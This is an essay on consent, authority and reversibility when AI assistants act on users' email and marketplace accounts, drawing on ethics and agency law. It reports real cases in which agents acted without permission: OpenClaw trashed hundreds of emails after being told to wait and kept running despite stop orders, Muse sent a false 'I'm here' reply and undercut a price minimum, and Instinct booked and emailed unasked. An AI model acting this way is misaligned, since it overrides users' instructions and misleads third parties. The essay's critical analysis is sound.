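# Consent, reversibility and inferred preferences in AI assistants that act without asking

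## Assistants that act on a user's accounts

Besides answering questions, newer AI assistants read a person's email, move files, fill in forms, book travel and pay for things through the person's own accounts. Companies usually market these programs as "agents". Each one uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary software turns some of the model's text into actions.

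When an assistant acts on a user's accounts without asking and the user objects, the argument tends to be about whether the user had consented, whether anyone can reverse the action, and whether the assistant should have acted on an unstated preference that it had inferred from, say, a year of unopened mail. In the early 1990s, researchers were already building mail assistants that learned by watching their users. Newer assistants can do far more, and some keep working while the user is asleep.

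### How an assistant acts

A language model produces only text, so it cannot delete an email itself. The developer therefore gives it a list of tools for actions such as searching the mailbox, moving a message to the trash or sending a message. Each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, known as a tool call, the surrounding software runs the matching command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then processes the longer text and produces its next output, which may be another tool call. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call, or when something outside the loop stops it.

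One short request can set off dozens of these rounds, and mistakes add up. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, says that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty. If errors are independent and the assistant never corrects one, the chance of completing all twenty steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

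The model's working text has a maximum length, which developers call the context window. This text holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool calls and everything the tools have returned. The model has no other record of the conversation, so a sentence that drops out of the text no longer affects what the model produces next.

Long jobs fill the context window. Many assistants then use context compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and carries on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added compaction to its apps in November 2025. Its *Release notes* (2026) describe the feature as summarising earlier messages when a chat approaches its limit. A summary can easily omit a single sentence from the user that sits above thousands of lines of email.

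Memory is text that the software stores outside the context and loads back into it later, so information from March can still affect what the assistant does in June. It may be a plain file that the assistant writes to. Since July 2026, memory in Anthropic's apps has been a set of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. Since August, users have been able to edit or delete each entry.

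Users can restrain an assistant with a standing instruction or a permission prompt. A standing instruction is something the user says once and expects to hold from then on, such as "ask me before you delete anything". A permission prompt is a request to the user to allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. The two can look alike on screen, since an assistant that follows the standing instruction will also stop and ask. But with a permission prompt, the software can hold the tool call until the user presses a button, and nothing the model writes will release it. A standing instruction is only text in the context or in a memory file, so it works only while the text is there and the model's output complies with it.

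### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue watched an AI assistant called OpenClaw clear hundreds of emails from her inbox after she had told it to wait. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident.

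Yue had run the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without problems before she tried it on her real one. She asked the assistant to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was far larger, and by her account its size triggered compaction, during which the assistant lost her instruction.

Weeks of testing could miss this if the test inbox is small. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of fifty messages fills an eighth of the window, so compaction never starts, however long the trial runs. The real inbox fills the window by the four-hundredth message. These numbers are invented, but with any fixed limit, a small enough test inbox would never trigger compaction.

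One command in Yue's screenshot, under the comment "Nuclear option", was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Another comment was about looping until the old mail was gone. Yue, who was on her phone, asked the assistant at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands kept running until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

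Afterwards she asked the assistant whether it remembered her instruction. Its reply, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* printed in full, began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The assistant acknowledged that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing a plan or getting approval, and said it had a new hard rule in a memory file: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute."

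The screenshots show the commands, Yue's attempts to stop them and the apology. Yue is the only source for the weeks of testing, the wording of the original instruction and the explanation by compaction. There is no particular reason to doubt her, since a director of alignment gains little by inventing what she called a "rookie mistake". But the press reports are based on her posts, so they do not independently confirm her account. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry with AI-generated text in a public database of AI incidents, does not confirm it either.

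The explanation by compaction is plausible but incomplete. The assistant's "I remember" is weak evidence against it, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction and because a model's account of its own earlier conduct is weak evidence of the cause. Yue also had doubts about the explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already gone through the assistant's files and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. She thought she might have missed one, but had not worked out whether she had. The loss of the first instruction also does not explain why three new orders to stop had no effect. It is unclear from her posts whether those orders waited in a queue while the commands ran, or reached the model and failed to change its output.

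The extent of the loss is also unclear. Goldman wrote that the assistant deleted Yue's "entire inbox", while the assistant itself reported hundreds of emails, some of which it had only archived. Archived mail stays in the account, and mail services commonly keep trashed messages for a while before erasing them, so Yue may have recovered everything. None of these reports says whether she did.

The assistant clearly acted without consent, since Yue had explicitly withheld permission. It is harder to say whether she could undo the damage, or whether any control within her reach would have stopped the assistant in time, since the only control that worked was in another place. The new rule in the memory file does little for either problem. It may survive the next compaction, but it is only text for the model to follow and does not block tool calls to the mailbox.

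The case is not evidence about inferred preferences, though. Yue had not said which messages she wanted to keep, but she had told the assistant that she would decide that herself. Even if it had deleted exactly the messages she would have deleted, it would still have broken her instruction.

### The personal assistants of 2026

OpenClaw was for people willing to run it on their own machine. Within months, large companies were offering always-on assistants to everyone else. Google was rolling out Gemini Spark by late May, when Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) described it. Meta launched Muse in September. OpenAI's "dots" followed on 29 September, as reported that day in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. All four can work on a computer in the company's cloud, so a job can continue after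 the user closes the app.

OpenAI sets the clearest limits on what its assistant, called a dot, may do unprompted. A dot can look through the user's connected accounts for useful news before anyone asks, and save private notes on what it finds. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes a help page saying that the tools for this research cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can write custom rules that loosen or tighten what a dot does on its own in other work, but these rules cannot lift the limits on unprompted research.

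Duet also mostly gathers and reports information when it acts unprompted. According to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked*, it checks connected accounts every few hours, then uses what it finds to prepare a morning briefing and flag items that need attention. Muse acts more freely. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises unrequested suggestions and action on details the user "only mentioned once". Once the user has shared a goal, Muse draws up a plan and advances the work on its own. Spark relies more on instructions. The user sets a task or a schedule, though an event such as a delayed flight can trigger scheduled work at a time the user did not choose.

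All the companies promise some form of user approval for actions with outside effects. Meta says Muse checks with the user on sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second program, Sentinel, stands between Muse and the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. A standing instruction cannot provide this kind of software check, but the check still depends on Sentinel sending the right actions to the user. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. Anthropic bars a few actions, such as trading securities, even when the user approves. It also concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency.

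Spark's safeguards can fail, and sources describe them differently. Duke University says that Spark "cannot execute high-stakes actions independently". Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* makes the weaker claim that Spark is "designed to ask you first". Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, says Spark should seek confirmation for actions including sending communications, modifying the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. It also warns that the safeguards guarantee nothing and that the user's active supervision matters most.

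Google warns that if Spark runs a scheduled task while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. A user who is present has two stop buttons. The one in the Chrome side panel ends only the web browsing, after which Spark works out how to continue and may switch to a browser in the cloud. The one in Spark's text box cancels the whole task. To undo an action in Google's mail, calendar or documents, the user follows a link that Spark supplies and makes the changes by hand.

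The products also differ in how much of their memory users can see or change. Muse users can tell it to "forget" specific things. Duet carries over the memory from the user's Claude account. Users currently cannot view or edit a dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app does not delete what the dot has already saved from it. The only remedy Search Engine Journal mentions is a reset, which deletes all of the dot's conversations, memories and scheduled tasks.

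### "Tidy my inbox"

A user might give far less guidance than Yue did, typing only "tidy my inbox". Among several thousand messages, the assistant finds about four hundred newsletters that the user has never opened. It also finds a dozen messages from a former partner, the latest three years old, which the user has not opened since the relationship ended. Deleting both groups would make the inbox tidier, but the user has told the assistant neither to go ahead nor to wait.

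The newsletters seem to be the sort of thing the user meant. Google describes "Declutter your inbox", a sample task for Spark, as summarising or archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from email lists. But archiving a newsletter is a milder step than deleting it, and the user's three-word request doesn't specify which to do.

The former partner's messages are a harder case because almost the same evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. Years without a click are equally consistent with a user who never wants to see the messages again and one who keeps them as mementos or because they may be needed in a dispute over money. A mistake would also do more harm, because those dozen messages may exist nowhere else that the user can reach, while next week's newsletter will arrive whatever the assistant does.

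A permission prompt would help here only if it gave the user enough information. According to Anthropic's description, Duet should ask before deleting either group. Spark's confirmation for modifying data might cover deletion, but Meta's examples for Muse do not include it. If a prompt does appear but reads only "Delete 412 messages?", a user who has newsletters in mind will press yes without knowing that a dozen of them are from the former partner.

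## What counts as a user's consent

A user who answers yes to "Delete 412 messages?" may not have consented to losing the dozen from a former partner. Philosophers and medical ethicists have argued for decades about what consent is and what makes it defective, mostly with doctors and patients in mind. The same questions come up when software deletes a person's mail.

### Four kinds of consent

Express consent is permission the user gave for a specific action, in words or by a deliberate choice. "Delete every newsletter I've never opened" is express consent to deleting those newsletters. Implied consent is permission that others can reasonably infer from what the user said or did, although the user never named the action. "Tidy my inbox" plausibly implies consent to archiving the newsletters, since archiving is an ordinary way to tidy and the user can still find them afterwards.

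Presumed and hypothetical consent involve no act of permission. Presumed consent means acting on the assumption that someone agrees. Some countries presume consent to organ donation, counting adults as donors unless they have opted out. Hypothetical consent is the claim that someone would have agreed if asked. An assistant that deletes the former partner's messages because most people would want them gone is presuming consent. If it has inferred from this user's behaviour that the user would say yes, it is relying on hypothetical consent.

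Philosophers disagree about whether a person must communicate consent to give it. John Kleinig, in *The Nature of Consent* (2010), treats consent as a communicative act, so on his view a user who privately hopes the messages will disappear has not consented. Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), locates consent in the person's state of mind. On her view, an assistant might correctly infer consent that the user has not communicated, but only if the user is in that state of mind at the time. A user who has not thought about the messages for three years probably has no attitude to their deletion, only a disposition to answer one way or the other if asked.

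### What a click on "Allow" covers

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), say that a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. On their account, consent must be informed and voluntary. Two other common conditions are that the permission is specific and that the person can withdraw it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes all four.

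Suppose a user connects a mailbox, and a screen asks whether the assistant may read, send and delete email. The user clicks "Allow". The click is voluntary in the ordinary sense, since nobody forced the user to install the product. But if the product will not work with less access, the user must either grant all three permissions or go without it.

The consent screen tells the user what the assistant will be able to do, but nobody yet knows what it will do. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not make a decision any less autonomous. A University of Oxford talk abstract, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, reports studies in which ordinary people counted consent as valid so long as the person was capable of autonomous decisions, even if the particular decision was not rational. On these views a careless click is still the user's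 own decision, but they do not settle what the user decided to permit.

A user who clicks to give an assistant access to a mailbox has not yet chosen what it should do there. The same click covers archiving a supermarket's newsletter and deleting a dead parent's letters, so it is too general to show that the user approved either one.

Users who click "Allow" on Instinct's terms can later stop the assistant's future access to their data, but can do very little else to withdraw consent. In August 2026 Claire Vo, who was testing the invite-only assistant, disconnected it from her Google account. Hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox. According to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), Instinct told her that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. Disconnecting the account had not deleted these copies, though this does not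 prove that Instinct was still fetching new mail. Another tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct would not delete its records of his Gmail until the company added a tool for that, after public complaints. In its terms, the company also claims a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to users' material, including for training models.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Meta's assistant Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from his screenshots. Robb had listed the keyboard at CA$15. A buyer arranged to collect it between 8 and 10 pm and reached Robb's building at about 9:15, but nobody came down. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb was out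 and knew nothing about the sale. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) reports that Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb what had happened.

Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. After going through the records with Meta, he found that he had permitted more than he thought. During setup, Muse had let him choose between one-off and permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, and he had picked "Allow Always". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that this permission covered a reply template containing the address, which Robb had entered himself as the pickup location. A Meta executive said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls".

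Robb consented to part of this. He expressly agreed to automatic messages, and a seller who enters a pickup address expects some buyer to receive it. That consent doesn't clearly extend to the visit, because handing over a keyboard requires someone to be at home, and Robb thought Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta's promise about sensitive actions gave him some reason to think so.

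To a programmer, permission to send "messages" covers one specific action. But a message can agree to a price, invite a stranger over or give a false account of where the user is, so the permission leaves very unclear what may happen to the user. Writing for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) similarly says in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* that an assistant may treat permission to reply as permission to disclose sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. According to Robb, Meta plans to make the prompt clearer. Clearer wording would have informed him better, but he would still have had to choose between approving every reply and approving anything Muse might write. A separate permission for accepting offers would have given him the choice he thought he had.

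Robb could have withdrawn the permission at any time if he had known that a sale was under way. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list what a person needs in order to oversee an agentic AI system: the power to intervene, access to what is going on, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Robb had the authority to act, but he did not learn about the deal until the buyer had gone.

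Muse made a clearer mistake with a different item, when it apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News. "Allow Always" does not excuse the error, because Robb had expressly ruled out the lower price.

### The argument for acting without asking

Informed and specific consent takes a lot of asking, and people buy assistants partly to get away from that. The main argument for acting without asking runs as follows:

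1. The user would agree to the action if asked.
2. The assistant has strong evidence of this.
3. Asking would cost the user attention.
4. Therefore the assistant may act without asking.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that strong evidence of agreement is enough to make an action permissible when asking would be some burden. People accept this in small matters. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) credits the philosopher Tom Dougherty with the example of a train passenger asleep at the last stop. A stranger may wake the passenger with a gentle touch, because the passenger would surely agree to it.

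Whether the user would agree depends on how the question is worded. Asked about the same messages on the same evening, a user might say yes to "Delete 412 old messages?" and no to "Delete everything your former partner wrote to you?" Even if the user would reliably say yes, that may not be enough. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. The argument shows at most that the user would agree to the deletion if asked, when it has to show that the user would agree to the assistant deleting the messages without asking.

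How well assistants infer preferences is a separate question from consent, but acting without asking also weakens the evidence about their accuracy. An assistant that asks may learn from the answer that its prediction was wrong, whereas if it acts without asking, it will find out only if the user notices the loss and complains.

The attention that questions take up is a better reason for standing rules than for guessing. An assistant that asked about four hundred newsletters one at a time would be useless, but one question about the dozen messages takes a few seconds. The user can decide how much attention to give. Someone who is tired of questions can tell the assistant never to ask about newsletters, and that instruction is actual consent, given in advance for a kind of action.

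The remaining premise is that a sufficiently safe prediction can stand in for permission. Enoch defends hypothetical consent against two standard objections. The first is that it is not consent, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. The second is that it adds nothing to the justification for an act. Suppose the assistant may delete the messages because the user would agree, and the user would agree because the messages are painful and useless. Then the pain and uselessness seem to justify the deletion without the agreement.

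Enoch replies that agreement can matter whatever the reasons behind it. An unconscious patient might want a blood transfusion because she fears death, because she feels a duty to her family or because she has a philosophy paper to finish. The transfusion is permissible because she would agree to it, so the doctor does not need to know which reason she has. Enoch compares this to solubility in water, which can explain a biological fact even though different physical structures could make a substance soluble.

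Enoch's answer to the charge that hypothetical consent is not consent depends on why actual consent matters in a given case. He imagines two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects for religious reasons. The other is afraid of needles and regards the fear as something to overcome. Treating the Christian Scientist seems worse, because her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, which is roughly a person's ability to live by commitments she endorses. Correctly predicting what she would say can help others respect that value.

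Acting on a prediction of someone's agreement cannot respect what Enoch calls sovereignty, which is having the final say over something that is yours to decide. For example, Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is concerned for his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, even though he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. So when the point of asking is to let the person decide, Enoch accepts the objection that a prediction of agreement is not an exercise of that person's will.

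Katie Jacobs Stanton's complaint about Instinct is about sovereignty. Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said in an August 2026 post, reported by TechCrunch on 24 August, that the assistant had emailed someone in her name without asking her. She called the message "innocuous" and might well have approved it, but she still cut off the assistant's access to her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) adds that Instinct's maker, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The evidence for the case is Stanton's own account, and the database's summary gives neither the contents of the email nor the permissions she had granted. She may have given Instinct no permission to send anything, or a broad permission that she understood more narrowly, as Robb did.

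Nonalienation and sovereignty both favour asking the user about the former partner's messages. To respect nonalienation by predicting what the user wants, the assistant would have to know which of the user's attitudes the user endorses, and it cannot learn that from unopened mail. The user may be avoiding the messages because of an aversion that, like the fear of needles, they hope to overcome before reading them. Sovereignty favours asking because the messages belong to the user, who is available to answer.

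A defender of acting without asking can reply that delegating is also an exercise of sovereignty. The user who typed "tidy my inbox" chose not to decide about every item, and an assistant that asks for approval on each newsletter disregards that choice. This seems right about the newsletters, because others can read permission in the user's instruction, which makes it a case of implied consent. The argument does not justify an assistant going beyond the instruction based on a prediction.

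### If the user is glad afterwards

Suppose the assistant deletes the dozen messages, and the user finds out and is glad. The gladness is good evidence that the user would have said yes. It may also mean that the user drops any complaint. But dropping a complaint is what people do when they had one, and it does not turn the earlier silence into a decision. (The law has a way to adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, called ratification, but its main business is who is bound by the act.)

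Enoch also doubts that patients' later feelings determine whether it was acceptable to treat them against their will. A patient who refused a transfusion out of fear of needles may be glad afterwards that she received it. So may the Christian Scientist, if her religion forbids accepting blood but doesn't regard the result as bad. Enoch still finds treating her more troubling than treating the anxious patient, even if both are equally happy afterwards.

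Later approval also comes too late to guide the decision. Suppose a hundred users each have three years of unopened messages. Ninety would be glad to lose them and ten would be distraught, but the assistant cannot tell which users are which, so it deletes everyone's messages on the same evidence. If a user's later gladness meant the deletion was not wrong, the same act would be wrong in only ten of the hundred cases. Some philosophers accept that luck can affect blame in this way. A company still has to choose one policy for all hundred users before it knows who will be glad. It will also receive fewer complaints than there are users harmed, because some of the ten will not notice the loss for years.

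Suppose the assistant could have asked without delay or expense, perhaps because the user was already chatting with it. Then the argument loses its third premise, and the assistant gained nothing by not asking except that the user could not say no. That makes the deletion harder to excuse. If asking would have been slow or expensive, the assistant has a better excuse, but it still acted on a prediction without the user's permission.

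Asking a user whether to delete messages from a former partner can hurt them by reminding them of that person, and a considerate human assistant might hesitate to ask too. The AI assistant can avoid both asking and deleting by leaving the messages where they have been for years and tidying everything else.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Unconscious patients and people with advanced dementia often cannot consent to medical treatment, so others have long decided for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Medical institutions therefore routinely rely on hypothetical consent, and researchers have measured how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices.

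*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed sixteen studies that asked patients and their surrogates about the same hypothetical medical situations. The surrogates, most of whom knew the patient well and were trying to get it right, predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them as a surrogate or had already discussed treatment with them.

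In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm that would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from the known preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018) that deciding a patient's treatment this way raises a problem similar to one in law, where courts are reluctant to find against a defendant on group statistics alone, even strong ones. Other critics said that the method ignores the patient's own reasons. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler replied in *Autonomy-based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* (2022) that these objections don't justify rejecting a tool that could give more patients the treatment they would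 have chosen.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the critics by proposing a language model trained on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect that person's values and reasons. The proposal, which was untested, would at least partly answer the complaint about group statistics. It cannot answer the complaint that the patient has not decided anything, but nobody can answer that for an unconscious patient. Enoch similarly says of his cases that sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once the patient is unconscious.

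The medical proposals for a personalised predictor are for patients who lack the capacity to decide. A doctor who used the predictor on a patient who could decide, and then operated without asking, could not justify this by citing the predictor's accuracy. A company might borrow the medical argument to defend an assistant that resembles the predictor because it has years of someone's mail, but an assistant's user can usually answer a question, even if the answer has to wait until morning.

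Doctors also face choices in which waiting may be fatal, whereas an assistant dealing with old messages can wait for the user's answer. The closest parallel to the medical case would be an airline cancelling a user's flight home while the user is under anaesthetic, with one seat left on the next plane. The user cannot answer, and the seat will be lost if the assistant waits, so strong evidence of what the user would want carries considerable weight.

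### People who gave no permission

Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it. Robb could let Muse use his account, but he could not consent on behalf of the buyer, who stood outside for about twenty minutes while Muse messaged him that the seller was there. Even if Robb had approved every message in advance, the buyer could still have complained about the false one. According to SMARTmania, the buyer had no reliable way to tell which messages came from a person, and Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". Labelled messages could still be false, but buyers could decide how far to trust them before setting out.

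Email senders have a weaker complaint, though there are far more of them. Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an assistant reading your inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". By convention, anyone who sends an email accepts that the recipient may keep it, delete it or show it to a secretary. This implied consent extends only as far as the sender could reasonably expect. A former partner who last wrote three years ago probably did not expect a company's software to read, summarise and store the message.

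Asking every sender would make mail assistants impossible, so the convention will have to be extended or users will have to limit what they connect. It already covers some actions better than others. Recipients have always been free to throw letters away, so if the user agrees to the deletion, the former partner has little reason to object. The former partner has more reason to object if the assistant quotes the messages to somebody else, because they confided only in the user.

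In July 2026, Meta presumed the consent of third parties. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into AI-generated pictures. Meta turned it on by default for public accounts and did not notify the people depicted. Most Instagram users had no chance to learn about the feature, so their silence was no evidence that they agreed. Presuming consent from silence makes some sense when people know what they could object to, as with a well-publicised organ donor register. Meta removed the feature on 10 July, three days after launch, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). People who appear in an inbox connected to an AI assistant are worse off in one respect, because they have no setting that lets them opt out.

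## What authority a request gives, and who bears the loss

When an assistant does more than its user permitted, somebody has to bear any resulting loss, such as a cancellation fee or lost mail. Who bears it depends on what the user's request authorized the assistant to do and on legal rules, most of which date from when agents were human and ordering software was simple.

### Access, task and authority

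An assistant's access is everything its tools and the user's accounts let it do. Its task is the result the user asked for. Its authority is the actions it is entitled to take for the user along the way. A cleaner with a house key can open every drawer. If the owner asks her to clean the study, she may lift the papers on the desk to dust under them, but not throw them out.

An assistant's access is usually wider than its authority because account permissions come in bundles. In Gmail, the permission that lets an outside assistant archive newsletters also lets it send mail as the user, including to the user's employer.

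The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead and left him with a $200 cancellation fee, as Vogel (2026) recounts in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* Instinct evidently had the access to make a booking, but Yeh had asked only for options. Choosing among them would have given him a chance to notice the fee, which is a reason to let him choose even if good tables go quickly and he obviously wanted dinner.

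### What "tidy my inbox" covers

Agency law deals with this problem when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The American Law Institute, a body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law in Restatements, which courts often follow although they are not statutes.

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must also fit what the principal has conveyed to the agent through words or conduct (section 2.01). This authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives (section 2.02).

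Incidental authority can extend to accepting contract terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms because someone who wants a roof presumably wants the roofers to take the ordinary steps to install it. By the same reasoning, an assistant told to buy a printer may click "I agree" at the checkout.

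If the assistant were a person, "tidy my inbox" would clearly cover archiving, since tidying an inbox means moving old messages out of it. That includes even the former partner's messages, although leaving them alone would be at least as sensible.

It is doubtful that a request to tidy mail authorizes an assistant to move messages to the trash. Many people tidy that way, and an assistant could reasonably believe that the user won't miss a supermarket's expired offers. But trashed mail is eventually deleted, so the user may lose anything they don't recover in time, and the request gives no reason to think they want to lose personal letters.

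A user who asks an assistant to tidy their inbox has not authorized it to delete mail permanently, because archiving is enough to make the inbox tidy. A request to "free up space" would be different, since archived mail takes up as much storage as before.

It is harder to tell whether a request to tidy an inbox covers unsubscribing. Unsubscribing removes no existing emails, but it stops the clutter from coming back, and Google includes it in its sample decluttering task. A user who chose that task after reading its description has asked for it, but a user who typed three words of their own has not clearly done so, and one of the four hundred newsletters may come from a child's school. Replying is more clearly outside the request, because it makes statements to other people in the user's name and the inbox can be tidy without it.

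Past dealings can widen the authority a request gives. Suppose the user gave the same instruction last month, saw that the assistant had moved the newsletters to the trash, and then repeated the instruction without comment. The assistant has a good reason to do the same again. But if the user has ignored a former partner's messages for three years, that is some evidence of what the user wants, even though the user conveyed nothing to the assistant by doing so. An assistant can therefore guess the user's wishes correctly and still exceed its authority.

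An express limit overrides any authority the task would otherwise imply. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions. A human assistant whom Yue had told to wait would have had no authority to delete anything. Under section 3.10, a principal can also revoke authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. It is unclear what counts as notice to a program, for instance if Yue's orders to stop were still waiting in a queue.

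### Why software is not a legal agent

These duties do not fall on the assistant. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) says a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. A program cannot take on a legal duty, and it has no money to pay damages.

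A user can be worse off with an AI assistant than with a human one. Muse apparently made an offer $100 below Robb's minimum. If a human assistant had done that and the buyer had accepted, Robb might have had to sell. Under the rule of apparent authority, an agent can bind the principal if something the principal did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. Robb had let the assistant negotiate, and the buyer could not know about the minimum. Robb could then have claimed the $100 from the human assistant, who had disobeyed him, but he cannot claim it from Muse.

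Robb might try to claim it from Meta, which is a legal person and could in principle be his agent. Meta would then owe him a duty to stay within his instructions and a duty of loyalty, which would matter if an assistant steered users towards its maker's business partners. But a court would have to find that Meta had agreed to act for Robb and had not merely supplied him with software. That finding is less likely because Meta writes the terms of service. Otherwise Robb has whatever rights contract and consumer law give him.

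### Approving the act afterwards

A principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which then has the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. If a human assistant had booked Yeh's table and Yeh had gone to the dinner, he could hardly have disowned the booking afterwards. He would also have had to accept the whole booking, including any terms he disliked.

People can ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, as their agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unwanted advertising text in which the court applied this rule. The plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified the text, which another firm had sent, and the court rejected the argument. If the rule is applied strictly, a user cannot ratify what a program did, but a court could reach much the same result by treating the user's later conduct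 as acceptance of the deal.

Ratification also generally requires knowledge of the important facts. A user who reads "Cleaned up 412 items" and replies "great, thanks" has not knowingly approved the loss of a dozen personal letters among them. Because no outsider made a deal in that case, approval could at most end the user's own complaint against the provider.

### Benevolent intervention

Legal systems with Roman roots have a doctrine called *negotiorum gestio* for cases where a person helps with another's affairs without any authority. One classic case is repairing a dilapidated house while the owner is away. As Jansen (2012) explains in *Management of Another’s Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, the modern common law has no such general doctrine and gives similar remedies only in narrow circumstances.

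The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules published by European scholars in 2009, covers the subject in Book V under the name "benevolent intervention in another's affairs". The rules are not law in any country, but they contain a useful test, which requires an intervener to have a reasonable ground for acting. The intervener has no such ground if it had a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes but didn't do so, or if it should have known that the principal would object.

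An intervener without a reasonable ground loses the protection of the rules, including repayment of its expenses and the power to make contracts in the principal's name, unless the principal promptly approves the act. An intervener with a reasonable ground must still take care, keep the principal informed where possible and account for what it did.

In law, an assistant is neither an agent nor an intervener, and a provider that acts under a contract with the user may fall outside Book V. The test is still a good standard for judging an assistant's actions. An assistant that can message the user has a reasonable opportunity to discover what the user wants done with the former partner's emails. If it deletes them without asking, it fails the test even if the user wanted them deleted.

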